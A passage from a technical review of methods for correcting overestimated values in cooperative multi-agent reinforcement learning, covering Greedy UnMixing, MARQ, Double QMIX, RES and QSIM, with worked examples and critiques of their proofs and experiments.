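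They also argue that monotonic decompositions help a team find its overestimates. A target that is too high raises every agent's utility for its part of that joint action, so the agents become more likely to repeat the action and discover its true value. In a decomposition that isn't monotonic, the same target can lower some utilities, so the team may keep using the false value without trying the joint action.

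Trying an overestimated joint action doesn't guarantee that the team will then choose well. If the team in the two-agent example tries (1, 1) as often as the other joint actions, the additive estimates become 5.5 for (0, 0), 0.5 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −4.5 for (1, 1). The team now avoids (1, 1), but it chooses (0, 0) and receives 0 instead of 6.

Li and colleagues propose three changes:

- Learning targets use more recorded rewards and rely less on estimates. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture, and a constant error b per backup accumulates to γ(1 − λ)b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, setting λ to 0.6 reduces the total from 99b to 39.6b. The recorded rewards partly reflect older policies, so λ starts at 1 and falls during training.
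- Each agent's utilities are the average of several networks, as in REValueD. Averaging several mixing networks did not help, probably because a mixing network receives only the state and not the actions.
- Methods that take the joint action as an input get a coarser description of it. In QPLEX, whose advantage weights had grown very large for a few joint actions, the change limits every weight to between 0 and 1.

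The first two changes improved QMIX on all 15 maps of a newer, more random StarCraft benchmark, especially in battles of 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Simply enlarging QMIX's networks made it worse, so the gain did not come from more parameters.

The same researchers tested whether pessimism also helps online. They took the lowest team value from a random subset drawn from ten networks, and the average win rate on three maps fell from 58% to 49% as the subset grew. DEMAR's minimum over several mixing networks did help QMIX online, but in tasks where QMIX's estimates were already growing out of control. Elsewhere, pessimism may keep a team from trying joint actions that would turn out well. In the crate game, two robots that know only the payoffs 0, 1 and 1 will lift together if they trust the additive guess of 2, and they will then learn that the actual payoff is 8. A strong enough penalty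 on the untried joint action would keep them from ever trying it.

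## Greedy UnMixing: shifting weight from the team value to individual values

A conservative penalty can act on the team value, on each agent's own values, or on both. In *Greedy UnMixing for Q-Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siu, Traish and Xu (2021) applied it to both and let the balance adjust during training. They first asked how much of the extra information in centralized training a team needs. Agents discard the mixing network before they act, so training may do better to rely on it less if it contributes little to learning or if its overestimates do harm. Unmixing shifts weight from the mixing network to the individual values so that agents don't learn interactions the task doesn't require.

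The first author's doctoral thesis, *Coordination, Detection and Collaboration in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siu, 2023), has some data on whether mixing helps. It compares independent learners with a team that trains a sum of utilities, using similar networks for both. The table gives their average returns.

| Task | Independent learners | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 12.98 | 12.25 |
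| Reference | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Spread | 1.78 | 2.03 |
| Tag | 27.6 | 7.8 |
| Waterworld | 7.49 | 7.52 |

The sum did somewhat better in Reference and Spread, where agents move to landmarks, but in every task except Tag the difference is smaller than the standard deviations. In Tag, a chasing game, the reward with the sum was less than a third as high. Tag normally includes prey whose interests oppose the pursuers', so adding their values together would make little sense. The thesis doesn't specify whether the sum included the prey's values.

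### From one penalty to two

In the simplest conservative team, agents learn independently, and each agent i has its own Conservative Q-Learning penalty, Rᵢ. Conservative QMIX instead applies a single penalty, R_mixer, to the mixed value, so the penalty compares joint actions.

Greedy UnMixing keeps both kinds of penalty and gives them separate weights. In the form that Siu gives in the thesis, the loss is

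α(R₁ + … + Rₙ) + α_mixer R_mixer + ½ E[(y − Q_mixer)²],

where the learning target y also uses the mixed value of the next state. The algorithm creates the agents' value networks, the mixing network and the two weights. At each training step it updates the networks to reduce this loss, and then updates the weights. After training, each agent acts on its own values, as in QMIX.

The weights can't follow the same gradient as the networks, because lowering the weight on a positive penalty lowers the loss, so both weights would shrink towards zero. The learned version is called GUM-lagrange, which suggests that it uses the rule in Kumar and colleagues' Conservative Q-Learning code, on which Siu built the method. That rule raises the weight while the penalty exceeds a chosen threshold and lowers it otherwise. If Greedy UnMixing works this way, α_mixer rises when the mixed value ranks joint actions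 that are rare in the data too highly.

In the 2021 paper, a larger weight means less influence, so raising α_mixer makes the mixing network matter less. Siu's thesis states the opposite rule. The paper's version fits the loss above better. The log-sum-exp form of the penalty equals the negative logarithm of the probability that a softmax over the values assigns to the recorded action, so minimizing it alone amounts to imitating the data. A large α_mixer therefore pulls the mixed value towards the recorded joint actions and makes rewards affect it less.

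But neither weight can remove the mixing network from this loss. The squared error contains only Q_mixer, and the individual values have no learning targets of their own. With α_mixer at zero, the method is still QMIX with penalties on the agents' utilities. According to the thesis, the method should turn into independent Q-learning as α_mixer approaches zero, but that would require a separate squared error for each agent.

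### Adding the individual and mixed values

The explicit variant, GUM-adanet, puts the weights on the values themselves. Its name comes from AdaNet, a method that builds a neural network by adding weighted components. If the individual values enter as a sum, the team value is

Q_adanet = α(Q₁ + … + Qₙ) + α_mixer Q_mixer.

In this variant, a larger α_mixer gives the mixing network more influence, so the thesis's rule is correct. With α_mixer at zero, the result is VDN multiplied by a constant, which is still not independent learning. As long as neither weight is negative, raising a utility never lowers the team value, and IGM holds.

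The slope for agent i is now α + α_mixer ∂Q_mixer/∂Qᵢ. A small α_mixer reduces the part of the slope that can grow during training, unless the mixing network's weights grow to compensate. The loss for this variant, as printed in the thesis, has no conservative penalty, so GUM-adanet differs from the other versions in its loss as well as in where it puts the weights.

### When a second penalty makes a difference

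For a plain sum of utilities, the two penalties are identical. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the sum over all joint actions separates into one factor per agent:

log Σ exp(Q₁(u₁) + … + Qₙ(uₙ)) = log Σ exp Q₁(u₁) + … + log Σ exp Qₙ(uₙ).

Subtracting the recorded action's value from both sides gives R_mixer = R₁ + … + Rₙ. Only the sum α + α_mixer then matters, so shifting weight from one penalty to the other changes nothing.

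The penalties do differ in QMIX, because its slopes can change. Suppose an agent has two actions. The one it always took in the data has a utility of 0, and the other has a utility of 6. The agent's individual penalty is then log(1 + e⁶), or about 6.0. If training cuts the untried action's utility to 0.6 and raises the slope from 1 to 10, that action still adds 6 to the team value, but the individual penalty falls to 1.04, while a penalty on the mixed value would stay the same.

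This is a reason to doubt Siu's claim that penalizing the individual values, without also penalizing the mixing network, is enough to give a lower bound. Pan and colleagues had already seen the same kind of compensation in QMIX, where the slopes kept growing when they held the utilities down.

### The lower-bound theorem

The main theoretical result states that, for any positive α, Greedy UnMixing never overestimates the value of the agents' policy. The proof treats the values as table entries and extends the derivation for a single conservative learner. Each round of updates replaces the estimated value V with

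BV − α(D₁ + … + Dₙ) − α_mixer D_joint,

where BV is the value from an ordinary update under the current policy. For a policy π, a penalized distribution μ and a data distribution β, each D is

D = Σ π(u) [μ(u)/β(u) − 1].

The proof assumes that μ equals π. Writing π as (π − β) + β and multiplying out gives

D = Σ (π(u) − β(u))²/β(u) + Σ π(u) − Σ β(u).

The last two sums both equal 1, so they cancel and leave the same non-negative quantity as for a single conservative learner. Every update therefore gives a value at or below what the ordinary update would give, and the estimate stays at or below the true value of the policy.

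The joint part of the proof has a sign error. Siu, Traish and Xu print + Σ β(u) where the expansion gives − Σ β(u), and the thesis repeats the error. With the plus sign, D_joint would be at least 2, even for a policy that matches the data perfectly, when it should be 0. The conclusion still holds because D_joint is non-negative with either sign, but the printed formula would exaggerate the underestimation. With α_mixer = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra 2 would add up to two points over repeated updates.

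A more serious difficulty is that the proof subtracts all the penalties from a single table and leaves out the mixing network. In the actual loss, the individual penalties act on the utilities and the squared error acts on the mixed value, and the mixing network determines how a change in one affects the other.

In the earlier game, the joint action (1, 1) is worth −10 but was never tried. The two penalties are identical when the mixer is a sum, so Greedy UnMixing with α = α_mixer = 0.5 gives the same estimates as a joint penalty of weight 1. The estimate for (1, 1) is then 6.1, and both agents still choose it. The method is meant to guard against unobserved joint actions like this one, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because D_joint divides by β(1, 1), which is zero.

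The assumption that μ equals π can also fail. The log-sum-exp penalty uses a soft-max distribution, while greedy agents always take the highest-valued action. Suppose an agent has two actions whose values differ by 0.1, and the better one makes up 90% of the data. A soft-max gives that action a probability of 0.525, so D for the greedy policy is 0.525/0.9 − 1 = −0.42. The penalty then raises the estimate of the greedy action instead of lowering it. As with a single conservative learner, "any positive α" is enough only when the targets are exact.

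Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't limit how far the estimates can fall. One example has five robots with five actions each, a joint table, γ = 0.99 and both weights set to 0.01. The policy's estimated value is 1.25 points too low if each robot's greedy action makes up 90% of its data, and more than 3,100 points too low if the data is uniform. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that value penalties can become excessively conservative in large joint action spaces, and proposes allowing some generalization to joint actions close to those in the data.

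A lower bound on the policy's value also doesn't preserve the order of the actions. Suppose action A is worth 10 and makes up 10% of the data, while action B is worth 9 and makes up the other 90%. If the policy always takes A and α is 0.2, the tabular formula gives

Q(A) = 10 − 0.2 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 8.2

Q(B) = 9 − 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 9.2.

The policy's estimated value of 8.2 is below its true value of 10, as the theorem guarantees, but the greedy action is now the worse of the two.

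The neural version also differs from the theorem in its loss function. It uses quantile regression, in which a network predicts several points of the distribution of returns instead of only the average. A quantile Huber loss replaces the squared error, so the proof's formula for the size of the reduction no longer applies. Because this loss grows only linearly for large errors, its pull towards the target is limited, and a strong enough penalty could push a table entry down indefinitely.

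### Tests on six tasks

The experiments covered six cooperative tasks:

- In Pong, agents control paddles and keep a ball in play, and each sees only its half of the field.
- In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball across the screen. Each agent controls one piston and sees only the area around it.
- In Pursuit, at least two pursuers must surround an evader to catch it.
- In Waterworld, agents collect food and avoid moving poison.
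- In Reference, each agent has to reach a landmark that only its teammates know, and the agents can communicate.
- In Spread, agents cover a set of landmarks without colliding.

The baselines were independent Q-learning, QMIX and three actor-critic methods. Two of these, MADDPG and LICA, use central critics during training. The third, from *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020), lets each agent also learn from its teammates' experience.

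The researchers averaged each method's returns over the last ten training iterations, using evaluations of 1,000 episodes in separate environments. Greedy UnMixing with learned weights matched or beat every baseline. The bar charts have error bars of one standard deviation, but the thesis doesn't state how many training runs the results represent. If the error bars cover only the last ten iterations of one run, they show how steady that run was, not how much results would vary across random seeds.

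In the comparison with QMIX, Greedy UnMixing also used quantile estimates and was adapted from the Conservative Q-Learning code, while QMIX came from a different software library. A higher return could therefore come from the quantile estimates or from differences between the implementations.

### What the ablations can separate

The ablations, which compare variants of the method, are more informative about the penalties.

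| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GUM | Individual and mixed penalties with fixed weights |
| GUM-lagrange | The same penalties with learned weights |
| GUM-adanet | Weighted sum of individual and mixed values |
| CQMIX | QMIX with a conservative penalty of fixed weight |
| CQMIX-lagrange | The same with a learned weight |
| QMIX-min and QMIX-mean | Minimum or mean of several estimates |

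GUM and GUM-lagrange did better than conservative QMIX in all six tasks. GUM-adanet did well in three tasks and worse than conservative QMIX in the other three. The missing penalty may explain those worse results, but the experiment doesn't test that. Taking a minimum or mean, as single-agent methods often do, gave worse results than the other approaches.

Adding individual penalties to conservative QMIX therefore seems to help, although it also increases the total penalty. Two further variants would have addressed the original question more directly. QMIX with only individual penalties would test the claim that the mixing network needs no penalty. A team of independent learners with conservative penalties would test whether the mixing network contributed anything to Greedy UnMixing's returns. The existing results don't show this because the independent baseline had no such penalty.

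The charts also don't show the learned weights. Training may have moved weight away from the mixing network in Waterworld and towards it in Spread, or it may have ended with similar weights in every task. Without those weights, a high return isn't enough to establish that unmixing took place.

The effect on overestimation is also unknown, because Siu, Traish and Xu report returns but don't plot estimated values against true ones. Pan and colleagues made that comparison for QMIX in the same year. In the thesis, Siu suggests that the extra penalty works by changing how fast the individual values learn relative to the mixing network, much as gradual updates slow down a target network. That could improve returns even if the estimates stayed too high.

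### Leaving out the mixing network altogether

The same researchers, Siu, Traish and Xu (2021), posted a companion paper, *Regularize! Don't Mix*, on the same day. Their method, Multi-Agent Regularized Q-learning (MARQ), removes the mixing network and lets independent Q-learners share experience instead. With several agents exploring at once, each learner has more data about its own actions without having to estimate a value for every joint action.

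An agent's experience may mislead a teammate that behaves differently. Siu's thesis argues that sharing without a correction makes the values too low. Its proof considers agent i learning from agent k's data and arrives at

Qᵢ(s, u) = y − α πᵢ(u|s)/πₖ(u|s),

where πᵢ and πₖ are the two agents' policies. But the loss in that proof already contains a term that pushes down the values of agent i's actions, with nothing to push up the recorded ones. If α is zero, as in ordinary Q-learning, the formula gives Qᵢ = y and the underestimation disappears. The proof therefore shows the effect of a one-sided penalty and not of sharing experience.

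MARQ restores the missing half of the penalty and adds a value error weighted by πᵢ/πₖ. If agent i would take an action with probability 0.6 and agent k took it with probability 0.2, the error counts three times as much. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, it counts a fifth as much. A setting λ controls the strength of this added term, and the main experiments used λ = 1.

Another version adds the cross-entropy between the policies to the loss, which is meant to make the agents explore in different ways. The sign in the thesis appears to be wrong. Minimizing a loss that contains this term with a positive weight makes the policies more alike, so encouraging diversity would require a negative weight. For example, if two agents each choose between two actions and both take the first with probability 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.33. If one agent's probabilities are reversed, it is 2.08.

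*Regularize! Don't Mix* reports in its abstract that MARQ consistently beat its baselines, learning in fewer steps and reaching higher returns. Siu later described the results on the same six tasks more cautiously, calling performance comparable if not stronger. MARQ trained faster than methods with a central mixing network, but more slowly than plain independent Q-learning because it also estimates quantiles. Performance was similar across a range of λ values but fell as λ approached zero. This drop suggests that shared experience plays some role in MARQ, but the reported results don't show how accurate the values were.

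### Later tests of related methods

The closest later test of independent values with a conservative penalty comes from offline learning. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) trained independent Q-learners with this penalty in StarCraft, without a mixing network or the global state. The Greedy UnMixing ablations did not include a team of this kind.

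They also tested plain imitation in StarCraft and two other simple methods in tasks with continuous actions. Across all the tasks, their best simple method matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. They used the original datasets, ten training runs per method, and the same settings for every scenario within an environment. Published methods therefore often had no clear advantage over simple ones. This is weaker evidence against mixing networks in particular, because some of the 35 successes came from continuous tasks and others may have come from imitation.

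In the same study, whether conservative QMIX beat imitation on the StarCraft map 8m depended on when training stopped. It was ahead during the first half of 50,000 training steps, then deteriorated and finished behind. An actor-critic method with a conservative penalty did better than conservative QMIX on 8m but worse on 5m_vs_6m. Formanek and colleagues also found that five earlier papers used nearly the same name, multi-agent Conservative Q-Learning, for very different algorithms, often describing them in little detail. A comparison with one of them is therefore weak evidence about CQMIX as Siu and colleagues built it.

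Later work on offline data limits reliance on joint values in another way. Jin and Montana (2026) change the actions of only some agents when computing an update and keep the recorded actions of the others. They found that this greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar joint actions if the agents acted fully or partly independently when the data were collected. Unlike unmixing, the method controls how many agents depart from the data at once, so it can keep a team value without relying on it for completely new joint actions.

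The later paper *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that sharing selected experiences improved performance more, and more consistently, than sharing everything. MARQ reweights a teammate's experience according to how likely the learner would be to act the same way, whereas this method limits which experiences the agents share. Both require agents similar enough to learn from each other's experience. Identical warehouse robots would meet this requirement more easily than a mix of robots and forklifts.

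## Changing the learning target: double estimators and averages over near-greedy actions

Conservative penalties lower estimates by adding a term to the loss, but the learning target can still contain the largest next-state estimate. Other corrections change the target. Some choose the next action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another, while others replace the maximum with an average over joint actions close to the greedy one.

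### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and picks one of them at random to update after each experience. If it picks Q_A, the learning target is

y = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), with a* = argmax Q_A(s′, a).

In the example of the robot with two routes to a shelf, both routes are worth 10, each estimate is either 9 or 11, and the larger estimate averages 10.5. If the robot has a second, independent pair of estimates, it can choose the route with the first pair and take that route's value from the second. An overestimate in the first pair doesn't make an overestimate in the second more likely, so the value in the target averages 10.

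If one route is worse, the double estimate is too low on average. Suppose the second route is worth 9.5, with estimates of 8.5 or 10.5. Using the first pair of estimates, the robot picks this route a quarter of the time, so the value from the second pair averages ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 9.5 = 9.875. This is the true average value of the routes the robot picks, but it is 0.125 below the value of the best route. The ordinary maximum averages 10.375, which is 0.375 too high.

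The method also needs the two tables to learn from different data, so each gets only half the experience and is noisier as a result. The update printed in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, changes both tables after every experience. If the tables start equal, they receive the same corrections and stay practically equal, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning.

### Double QMIX and the delayed copy

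Fu and colleagues applied the idea to teams in a method called Double QMIX. The current network chooses each agent's highest-utility action, which gives a joint action u*. The target network then supplies the value of u*:

y = r + γ Q_tot(τ′, u*; target network).

The method needs no additional networks, and because of IGM the choice of u* takes only one maximum per agent.

Fu and colleagues first tested two independent networks in their simulation of a sum of utilities, each off by at most 1. They averaged the bias over 1,000 random examples for each combination of team size and number of actions. For ten agents with five actions each, the formula for a sum gives a bias of 6.67 with a single network. With two independent networks, the average bias stayed below 0.128 for every combination. Its expected value is zero because all of an agent's actions had the same true value. An average over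 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.06 for ten agents, so sampling error alone could explain a value as large as 0.128.

In real training, however, the second network is an older copy of the first. Right after each copy, the two networks are identical, so the target is the ordinary maximum. Later they differ somewhat, but they still share most of their training history. With a buffer of 5,000 episodes and a copy every 200 episodes, at most 4% of the stored episodes are newer than the copy.

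Suppose all true values are equal and the two networks' errors for each action are Gaussian, with the same spread and a correlation of ρ. If the current network's error for an action is x, the target network's error for it averages ρx, so the bias of the double estimate is ρ times the ordinary maximization bias. At ρ = 0.9, Double QMIX would remove a tenth of the bias. *Deep Double Q-learning* likewise describes the single-agent version with a target network as only a partial remedy.

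Fu and colleagues tried to make the networks differ more by copying only once every 1,000 episodes. In StarCraft battles with 5, 8 and 9 units, Double QMIX had a higher average win rate than QMIX over four runs, and its lead was larger with 8 units than with 5. But the copying interval was the one setting they tuned for Double QMIX, so part of the gain may come from less frequent copying. They measured only win rates in these battles, not the accuracy of the values.

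Baselines in later papers usually include this correction. Pan and colleagues report that PyMARL, the standard software for QMIX, uses double estimates by default, and that QMIX also used them in their predator-prey game.

### Minimums, trimmed averages and weighted estimates

In actor-critic teams, policies drift towards actions that the critic overvalues, even though the agents don't search for a maximum. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann, Gabler and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent two critics that see the whole team's observations and actions, and uses the lower of their two values in the target. If the critics' errors are independent and uniform between −e and e, the lower error averages −e/3.

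They measured overestimation in MADDPG and underestimation in their own method, which still achieved higher returns. Underestimation can do less harm because a policy trained to maximize estimated value avoids underestimated actions but favors overestimated ones.

*Sub-AVG* (2022) keeps several older copies of the target network, discards their larger values and averages the rest. If four copies value the next state at 8, 9, 10 and 13, the method drops the 13 and averages the other three to get 9. This lowers the target when the copies' values differ, but not when they all have the same error.

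Another approach mixes the maximum with the double estimate, as WDDQN did for independent learners. λWD QMIX, which Li, Zhang and colleagues list among the corrections for teams, does this for each agent's utilities and also uses recorded rewards from several steps. In the example with routes worth 10 and 9.5, the maximum is 0.375 too high and the double estimate is 0.125 too low, so a weight of ¼ on the maximum cancels the bias. If both routes are worth 10, the double estimate is unbiased and the maximum should get no weight. The right weight therefore depends on the routes' true values, which are unknown during learning.

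### RES: a softmax over near-greedy joint actions

Pan and colleagues' method, RES, short for "regularized softmax", replaces the maximum with a weighted average:

Σ w(u) Q_tot(s′, u), with w(u) = exp(β Q_tot(s′, u)) / Σ exp(β Q_tot(s′, v)).

The second sum runs over all candidate joint actions v. A large β gives nearly all the weight to the highest estimate, and β = 0 gives the plain average. The current network computes the weights, and the target network supplies the values.

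With five robots that have five actions each, an average over all 3,125 joint actions would be slow, and most of the estimates in it would be unreliable. RES therefore averages over only the near-greedy joint actions, meaning the greedy one and those that differ from it in only one agent's action. For n agents with m actions each, this gives n × m candidates, or 25 for the five robots. The greedy joint action is counted once for each agent, so only 21 of the 25 are distinct.

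These 21 joint actions also have the most data. With ε = 0.05, all five robots take their greedy actions 82% of the time and exactly one deviates 17% of the time, so near-greedy joint actions make up more than 98% of those the team takes.

In predator-prey, training took 4.8 hours with QMIX, 5.2 hours with RES and 10.7 hours with a softmax over all joint actions. That game has only 125 joint actions, and the gap would widen quickly in larger teams. RES also earned higher returns than both the full softmax and a version that sampled the same number of joint actions at random. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the more reliable estimates of near-greedy joint actions. The full softmax may also do worse because it includes joint actions in which two or three predators deviate at once, which lowers the target further.

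Their theorem on the approximation is of little help here. It bounds the gap between the two averages by 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward, times

N / (N + exp(βΔ)),

where N is the number of joint actions left out and Δ is the lead of the greedy joint action over the best of these. The gap vanishes as β grows. But in predator-prey β was 0.05 and N was 112, so for a lead of 5 points the fraction is 0.99 and the bound rules out almost nothing. The proof also assumes that no estimate exceeds the largest possible return, which fails when estimates explode. The case for RES therefore rests on its results and not on its closeness to the full softmax.

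### How much bias a near-greedy average can remove

In a plain sum of utilities, averaging over near-greedy joint actions removes little maximization bias. Each of the 25 candidates changes one robot's action and keeps the other four at their highest utilities, errors included. If all true values are equal, averaging over robot i's five candidates replaces its highest utility with its average utility, which removes that robot's share of the bias and leaves the other four shares. The plain average over all 25 candidates therefore removes only one fifth of the total bias.

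With uniform errors, the plain average reduces the bias from 3.33e to 2.67e, or to 2.54e if the greedy joint action is counted only once. In a team of n robots, the plain average over the n × m candidates removes 1/n of the bias, so it corrects a smaller share in larger teams. A softmax removes less than the plain average because it gives more weight to higher estimates. In a joint table with independent errors, by contrast, a plain average over 21 joint actions would remove at least 95% of the bias.

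Applying the softmax to each agent's utilities would lower every agent's share of the team value at once. Pan and colleagues tried this and found strong underestimation and much lower returns. To see why, consider five robots whose utilities are correctly estimated as 1 for the greedy action and 0 for each of the other four, so that the greedy joint action is worth 5. Averaging each robot's utilities and summing the averages gives a team value of 1, while averaging over the 25 near-greedy candidates gives 4.2.

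Gan and colleagues proposed soft Mellowmax, another smooth substitute for the maximum. They derived bounds on how much overestimation it removes in a team, again assuming limited slopes in the mixing network. When Pan and colleagues tested it with tuned settings, it did not stop the severe overestimation and obtained much less reward than RES.

### The pull towards observed returns

The other part of RES is a term in the loss that pulls the team value towards R, the discounted return that the team received from that point in the recorded episode:

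(y₀ − Q_tot)² + λ (Q_tot − R)², with y₀ = r + γ × softmax value.

The derivative of this loss with respect to Q_tot is −2(y₀ − Q_tot) + 2λ(Q_tot − R). Collecting terms gives the derivative of an ordinary squared error, multiplied by 1 + λ, with the target

y = (y₀ + λR) / (1 + λ).

RES is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with this mixed target and a learning rate 1 + λ times as high. At λ = 0.05, which Pan and colleagues used in predator-prey, the recorded return makes up 4.8% of the target.

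This small share has a large effect because bootstrapping compounds it. A constant bias b per backup accumulates to γb/(1 + λ − γ) instead of γb/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, the total is 16.5b instead of 99b. If the bias is a fraction c of the current estimate, the estimate grows without limit only if c exceeds (1 + λ)/γ − 1, which is 6.1% instead of 1.01%.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in the returns. Recorded episodes include exploration and older policies, so R is often lower than what the current team could get. If R is too low by d in every state of an endless task, the estimates settle λd/(1 + λ − γ) too low, which is 0.83d at these settings. So although R makes up only 4.8% of each target, 83% of its error ends up in the final estimate. The effect is smaller in short episodes, but it is a reason to choose λ carefully.

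Pan and colleagues found that performance collapsed when λ was too small and learning slowed when it was too large. They used 0.01 for a communication task, 0.05 for two pursuit tasks and 0.5 for the landmark game with an opponent. With these values, the return makes up between 1% and 33% of the target by weight.

They also tried an N-step return, which adds up the rewards from N recorded steps and then bootstraps. The estimates still exploded, almost exactly as in QMIX, because the N-step return also contains Q_tot. Penalizing only estimates above the return gave nearly the same values as the full penalty, because estimates were above the return in 94.4% of cases on average.

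In predator-prey, the pull alone stopped the explosion but left some overestimation. Adding the softmax reduced it further and sped up learning, and the complete method, RES, had the smallest measured bias of the methods compared. The paper also proves that RES's bias is no higher than that of the pull alone, which is no higher than QMIX's. This theorem is less informative than the measurements because it counts underestimation as negative bias, so a method whose values were all far too low would also satisfy it.

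### QSIM: weights from the effects of actions

Li, Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness of the softmax in RES, which is that an error that raises the estimate of a near-greedy joint action also raises that action's weight. Their method, QSIM, keeps the same candidates but bases the weights on how similar an agent's action is to its greedy one.

To measure similarity, QSIM trains an encoder and a predictor alongside the value network. The encoder turns an agent's observation, the global state and one of the agent's actions into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor uses the embeddings of all the agents to predict their next observations. Training reduces the squared prediction error, so actions with similar effects should get similar embeddings.

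For each agent i and action j, the method then calculates the similarity Sᵢⱼ, the cosine of the angle between that action's embedding and the greedy action's. It is 1 for the greedy action itself. The weights are

wᵢⱼ = exp(κSᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(κSᵢₖ),

where the sum runs over agent i's actions and κ is 3. Actions with negative similarity get no weight. The target is the weighted sum of r + γQ_tot(τ′, c) over all candidates c, with values from the target network.

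In StarCraft, one shooting unit's attacks on different enemies had similar embeddings, which were clearly different from those of its movements. The extra network increased training time only slightly, from 231.19 milliseconds per step for QMIX to 231.96.

### One target under each rule

Suppose two robots have three actions each, the team value is the sum of their utilities, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. For simplicity, assume the current and target networks give the same values.

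| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: utility | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot 1: similarity to a | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Robot 2: utility | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Robot 2: similarity to a | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The greedy joint action is (a, a), with a value of 10. The other near-greedy joint actions are (b, a) with 9, (c, a) with 6, (a, b) with 8 and (a, c) with 7.

The maximum gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. For a softmax with β = 1, the five joint actions get weights of 0.636, 0.234, 0.012, 0.086 and 0.032, in the order above. The weighted average is 9.45, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9.45 = 9.51. If the recorded return is 8 and λ is 0.05, the pull toward that return lowers the target to (9.51 + 0.4)/1.05 = 9.44.

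For QSIM, robot 1's weights are 0.553, 0.410 and 0.037, and its three candidates average 9.44. Robot 2's weights are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, and its candidates average 9.53. The mean of these two averages is 9.49, which gives a target of 9.54.

| Rule | Next-state value | Learning target |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Softmax, near-greedy, β = 1 | 9.45 | 9.51 |
| Softmax, all nine joint actions, β = 1 | 9.33 | 9.39 |
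| Softmax, near-greedy, β = 0.05 | 8.10 | 8.29 |
| QSIM, mean over the robots | 9.49 | 9.54 |
| QSIM, formula as printed | 18.97 | 19.08 |

### QSIM's lower-bound theorem

The last row follows from the formula in the paper. The weights of each agent's actions sum to 1, so the weights of all the candidates sum to n, the number of agents. With two robots, the target as printed is (1 + 0.9 × 9.44) + (1 + 0.9 × 9.53), almost twice the maximum.

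Li, Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite in a theorem, which states that QSIM's next-state value never exceeds the greedy one. Their conference paper gives no proof, and the appendix to their longer version provides one. The proof assumes that all the weights together sum to 1 because of the softmax, but the softmax as printed guarantees only that each agent's weights sum to 1.

This error is probably in the printed formula, not the trained system. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the printed rule would multiply next-state values by 4.95 in every round of updates, and learning would soon fail. The paper's equal-weight ablation gives each of the n × m candidates a weight of 1/(nm), so the weights sum to 1. The paper describes this as the formula's result at κ = 0, but the printed formula would give 1/m. Dividing every weight by n corrects both the formula and this step of the proof.

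Even after that repair, the proof has a second problem. It assumes that the greedy joint action u*, which is chosen by the current network, also has the highest value in the target network, but the two networks can rank joint actions differently. Suppose that in the example above the target network values (a, a) at 8, (b, a) at 9 and the other three near-greedy joint actions at 7. With the same similarity weights, QSIM's next-state value is 8.08. Double QMIX would use 8, so QSIM raises the target in this case.

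The repaired proof does show that QSIM's value never exceeds the target network's own maximum, and the same is true of the softmax in RES. But neither method is guaranteed to stay at or below the double estimate that PyMARL's QMIX uses, although the two networks probably rarely disagree by much.

### When an average is too low

A target can have a valid upper limit and still be inaccurate. If the estimates in the worked example are correct, the best next-state value is 10, and both averages are about half a point too low. If these shortfalls recurred at every step, they would add up to 4.9 points for the softmax with β = 1 and 4.6 for QSIM.

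The shortfall is largest where the team has to coordinate precisely, and it can change which action is greedy one step earlier. Suppose five robots choose between an open floor, where every joint action is worth 10, and a narrow aisle, where one joint action is worth 10.8 and all the others 0. If all estimates are correct, the aisle has the higher maximum. But a softmax average over near-greedy joint actions with β = 0.05 gives the aisle a value of only 0.85, so the robots would choose the floor. With β = 5, which Pan and colleagues used in StarCraft, the average is the correct 10.8.

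QSIM's result depends on the embeddings. If every other action has a similarity of 0 to the greedy action, the greedy action keeps 83% of the weight and the aisle is worth 9.0, so the team wrongly prefers the open floor. If the similarities are negative, those actions get no weight and the aisle is worth 10.8. QSIM can also give a bad action a high weight, because two actions can have nearly the same effect on the next observations but very different consequences later.

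### Comparing the results

The corrections differ in what they put into the target and in the errors they leave there.

| Method | Next-state value in the target | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Double QMIX | Target network's value for the current network's greedy joint action | Errors that both networks share |
| Twin critics | Lower of two critics' values | Shared errors, underestimation |
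| Sub-AVG | Average over older copies without the larger values | Errors that all the copies share |
| RES | Near-greedy softmax, with a pull towards the recorded return | Low returns from older policies, choice of λ |
| QSIM | Near-greedy average weighted by similarity | Most of the bias in a large sum |

Pan and colleagues reported that RES beat QMIX on every StarCraft map they tested. Li, Zhang and colleagues later compared both methods with QSIM and found mixed results for RES. The table shows median win rates over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

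| Map | QMIX | RES | QSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 97.9% (0.7) | 98.3% (0.5) | 99.4% (0.2) |
| 1c3s5z | 93.8% (4.1) | 77.9% (28.6) | 97.5% (0.8) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 84.0% (17.8) | 84.0% (3.4) | 86.3% (2.0) |
| 3s5z | 90.2% (2.6) | 88.1% (28.0) | 96.5% (1.1) |
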